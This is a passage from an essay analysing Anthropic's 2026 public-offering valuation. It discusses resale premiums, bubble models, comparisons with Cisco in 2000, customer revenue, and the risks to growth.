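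Pricing still depends on the distant future, though, because someone has to pay ten times revenue at the end of 2028 and will want a reason to. With a 25% margin and a 10% discount rate, a multiple of ten requires cash flow to grow by 7.5% a year for ever. A fund that uses the table is relying on other people to believe in such growth in 2028.

Beliefs about automation can also affect a price indirectly. If Palantir's shareholders pay 53 times revenue partly because they expect AI to replace office workers, and Anthropic's buyers copy that multiple, Anthropic's price will reflect the same expectation. The pricing-in version of the claim could then be true of Anthropic's price even if none of its buyers had thought about automation. But Palantir's price may also reflect many other expectations, and buyers who copy its multiple copy those too.

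### Buying to resell

An investor can also plan to sell a stake long before anyone knows whether machines will do most work. Coatue showed prospective investors slides in January projecting that Anthropic would be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030, about five times the valuation in its February round. Investors who bought in May at a valuation of $965 billion saw Anthropic list at $1.5 trillion within six months. Their gain per share was somewhat smaller than the rise in valuation because the company had issued new shares, but it did not depend on what happens to labour in the 2030s.

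Venture funds usually have to return their investors' money after about ten years, so they must think about resale. Garfinkle notes that at least 100 venture firms had backed Anthropic by the time it filed for a listing.

In 2003 the economists José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong built a model of the resale motive that Harrison and Kreps had described. In their model, two groups of investors follow the same news, but each is overconfident about a different part of it, so they keep disagreeing and which group is more optimistic sometimes changes. Nobody can sell short. Whoever owns the share also owns an option to sell it to the other group when that group becomes more optimistic.

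Suppose both groups now think a share's future profits are worth $80. Next year each group will raise its estimate to $100 or lower it to $60, with equal chances and independently of the other. An owner who never sells has a share worth $80 on average. An owner who can sell gets $100 if at least one group raises its estimate, which happens three times in four, and $60 otherwise. That averages $90, so leaving aside interest, investors would pay $90 today for profits they all value at $80. If the estimates might move to $120 or $40 instead, investors would pay $100.

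The extra $10 or $20 comes entirely from expected disagreement, not from a forecast of distant profits, and investors have plenty to disagree about with AI. If resale accounts for a ninth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, as in the $90 example, only $1.33 trillion reflects what buyers think the business will earn. For a company worth $1 trillion without automation and $4.3 trillion with it, that lowers the implied chance of automation from 15% to 10%.

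Anthropic's public offering provides only weak evidence against a resale premium. Existing shareholders supplied just 23.6 million of the 980 million shares sold, or 2.4%, and received about $2 billion at $83 a share. Owners who thought they had found more optimistic buyers might have sold much more. But banks often limit such sales, and owners who expected the price to rise would also have waited.

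The model fits newly listed shares better than private ones, because it requires that owners can sell quickly when opinions change. It also predicts heavy trading and large price swings. Anthropic's share price has swung, but investors can now sell the shares short, which should shrink the premium. Someone who bought in a private round could still have paid extra for the prospect of reselling in a market where opinions differ.

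### The bubble debate

Wang and Chen split a price into the value of expected future cash and a *bubble component*, which people pay only because they expect others to pay more later. Investors who recognise the bubble can still be willing to pay for it if they expect it to grow fast enough. If a $100 share includes a $20 bubble and investors require a return of 15% a year, they must expect the bubble to be worth $23 next year. If they also see a 20% chance that it bursts, it has to reach $28.75 in the case where it survives, a rise of 44%. A bubble that investors know might burst must therefore grow very fast, which is one reason economists look for accelerating prices.

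The acceleration in Anthropic's price is weak evidence of a bubble, because its revenue accelerated too. A better test compares the price with an estimate of what the company is worth, but those estimates differ enormously. The listing price was about 1% above Damodaran's October estimate, and the price on 4 December was about 49% above it. The listing price was more than ten times the lowest of New Constructs' estimates, $144 billion. People who disagree about whether Anthropic is a bubble mostly disagree about its future profits.

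A bubble also wouldn't show what investors believe about labour. They might overpay because they hope to resell, in which case they expect less automation than the price implies, or because they expect far more automation than will happen. In the second case, the likelihood version could be true of them even though the shares would be a bad investment.

Several facts make a bubble plausible. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend about $765 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than six times what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in. Surveys find that many businesses use AI but fewer have profited from it. Wang and Chen also worry about circular demand, where one AI company's sales depend on another's continued spending. This can happen when suppliers invest in a lab. Past technology booms often attracted too much money even when the technology succeeded.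 Research they cite found that industries whose share prices had risen sharply were more likely to crash afterwards, though their average returns were not unusually low.

Other facts count against a pure bubble. Experiments have found that AI makes people more productive at writing and customer support, and chipmakers are earning real profits from scarce chips. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They wrote in May and proposed tests but did not run them, so their conclusion is a judgement about the evidence.

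Anthropic's defenders mostly point to its revenue. Brunicki told Nolan that leading AI companies already have substantial sales, whereas many internet companies in the 1990s went public based on their user numbers. This point is fair but limited. The 199 internet companies that Mary Meeker followed in 1999 lost $6.2 billion on sales of $21 billion, or about 30 cents per dollar of sales. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was about 4 cents per dollar.

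However, revenue did not protect investors who bought Cisco shares at their peak. Cisco made equipment that carried internet traffic, and it is a better comparison for Anthropic than a website with no sales. It was profitable, its sales rose 55% to $18.9 billion in its 2000 fiscal year, and investors valued it at more than $500 billion in March 2000. Many of its customers were telephone and internet companies that were spending investors' money. When that money ran out, Cisco's quarterly sales fell by about 30% in early 2001. Its shares lost more than 80% of their value and did not return to their old peak until December 2025.

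So it matters who Anthropic's customers are and whether they could keep paying in a slump. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. Large companies can easily afford that without money from AI investors, which makes Anthropic's sales to them safer than many of Cisco's were.

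The same number gives an upper limit on how much labour these customers have replaced so far. If Anthropic receives 10 cents for each dollar of pay it replaces, it has replaced work worth less than 1% of these customers' expenses. If pay is a quarter of those expenses, that is less than 4% of their payroll. The true figure is probably far lower, because much of their spending on Anthropic helps employees who still have their jobs.

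Some of Anthropic's other revenue looks less secure. The company disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some experts attribute much of this revenue to *distillation*, in which a developer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. Developers who do this may later compete with Anthropic.

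Growth is the least reliable part of the defence. Anthropic warned in the October filing that it expects growth to slow, perhaps significantly (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*). David Merkel of the investment firm Aleph Investments told Wang that Anthropic could well reach $2 trillion, but wondered whether it would stay there and whether AI adds that much productivity. If Anthropic meets its forecast of $195 billion in revenue in 2028, but growth has slowed so much that investors pay only seven times revenue, the company will be worth about $1.4 trillion. A buyer at the December price would then have lost more than a third of their money.
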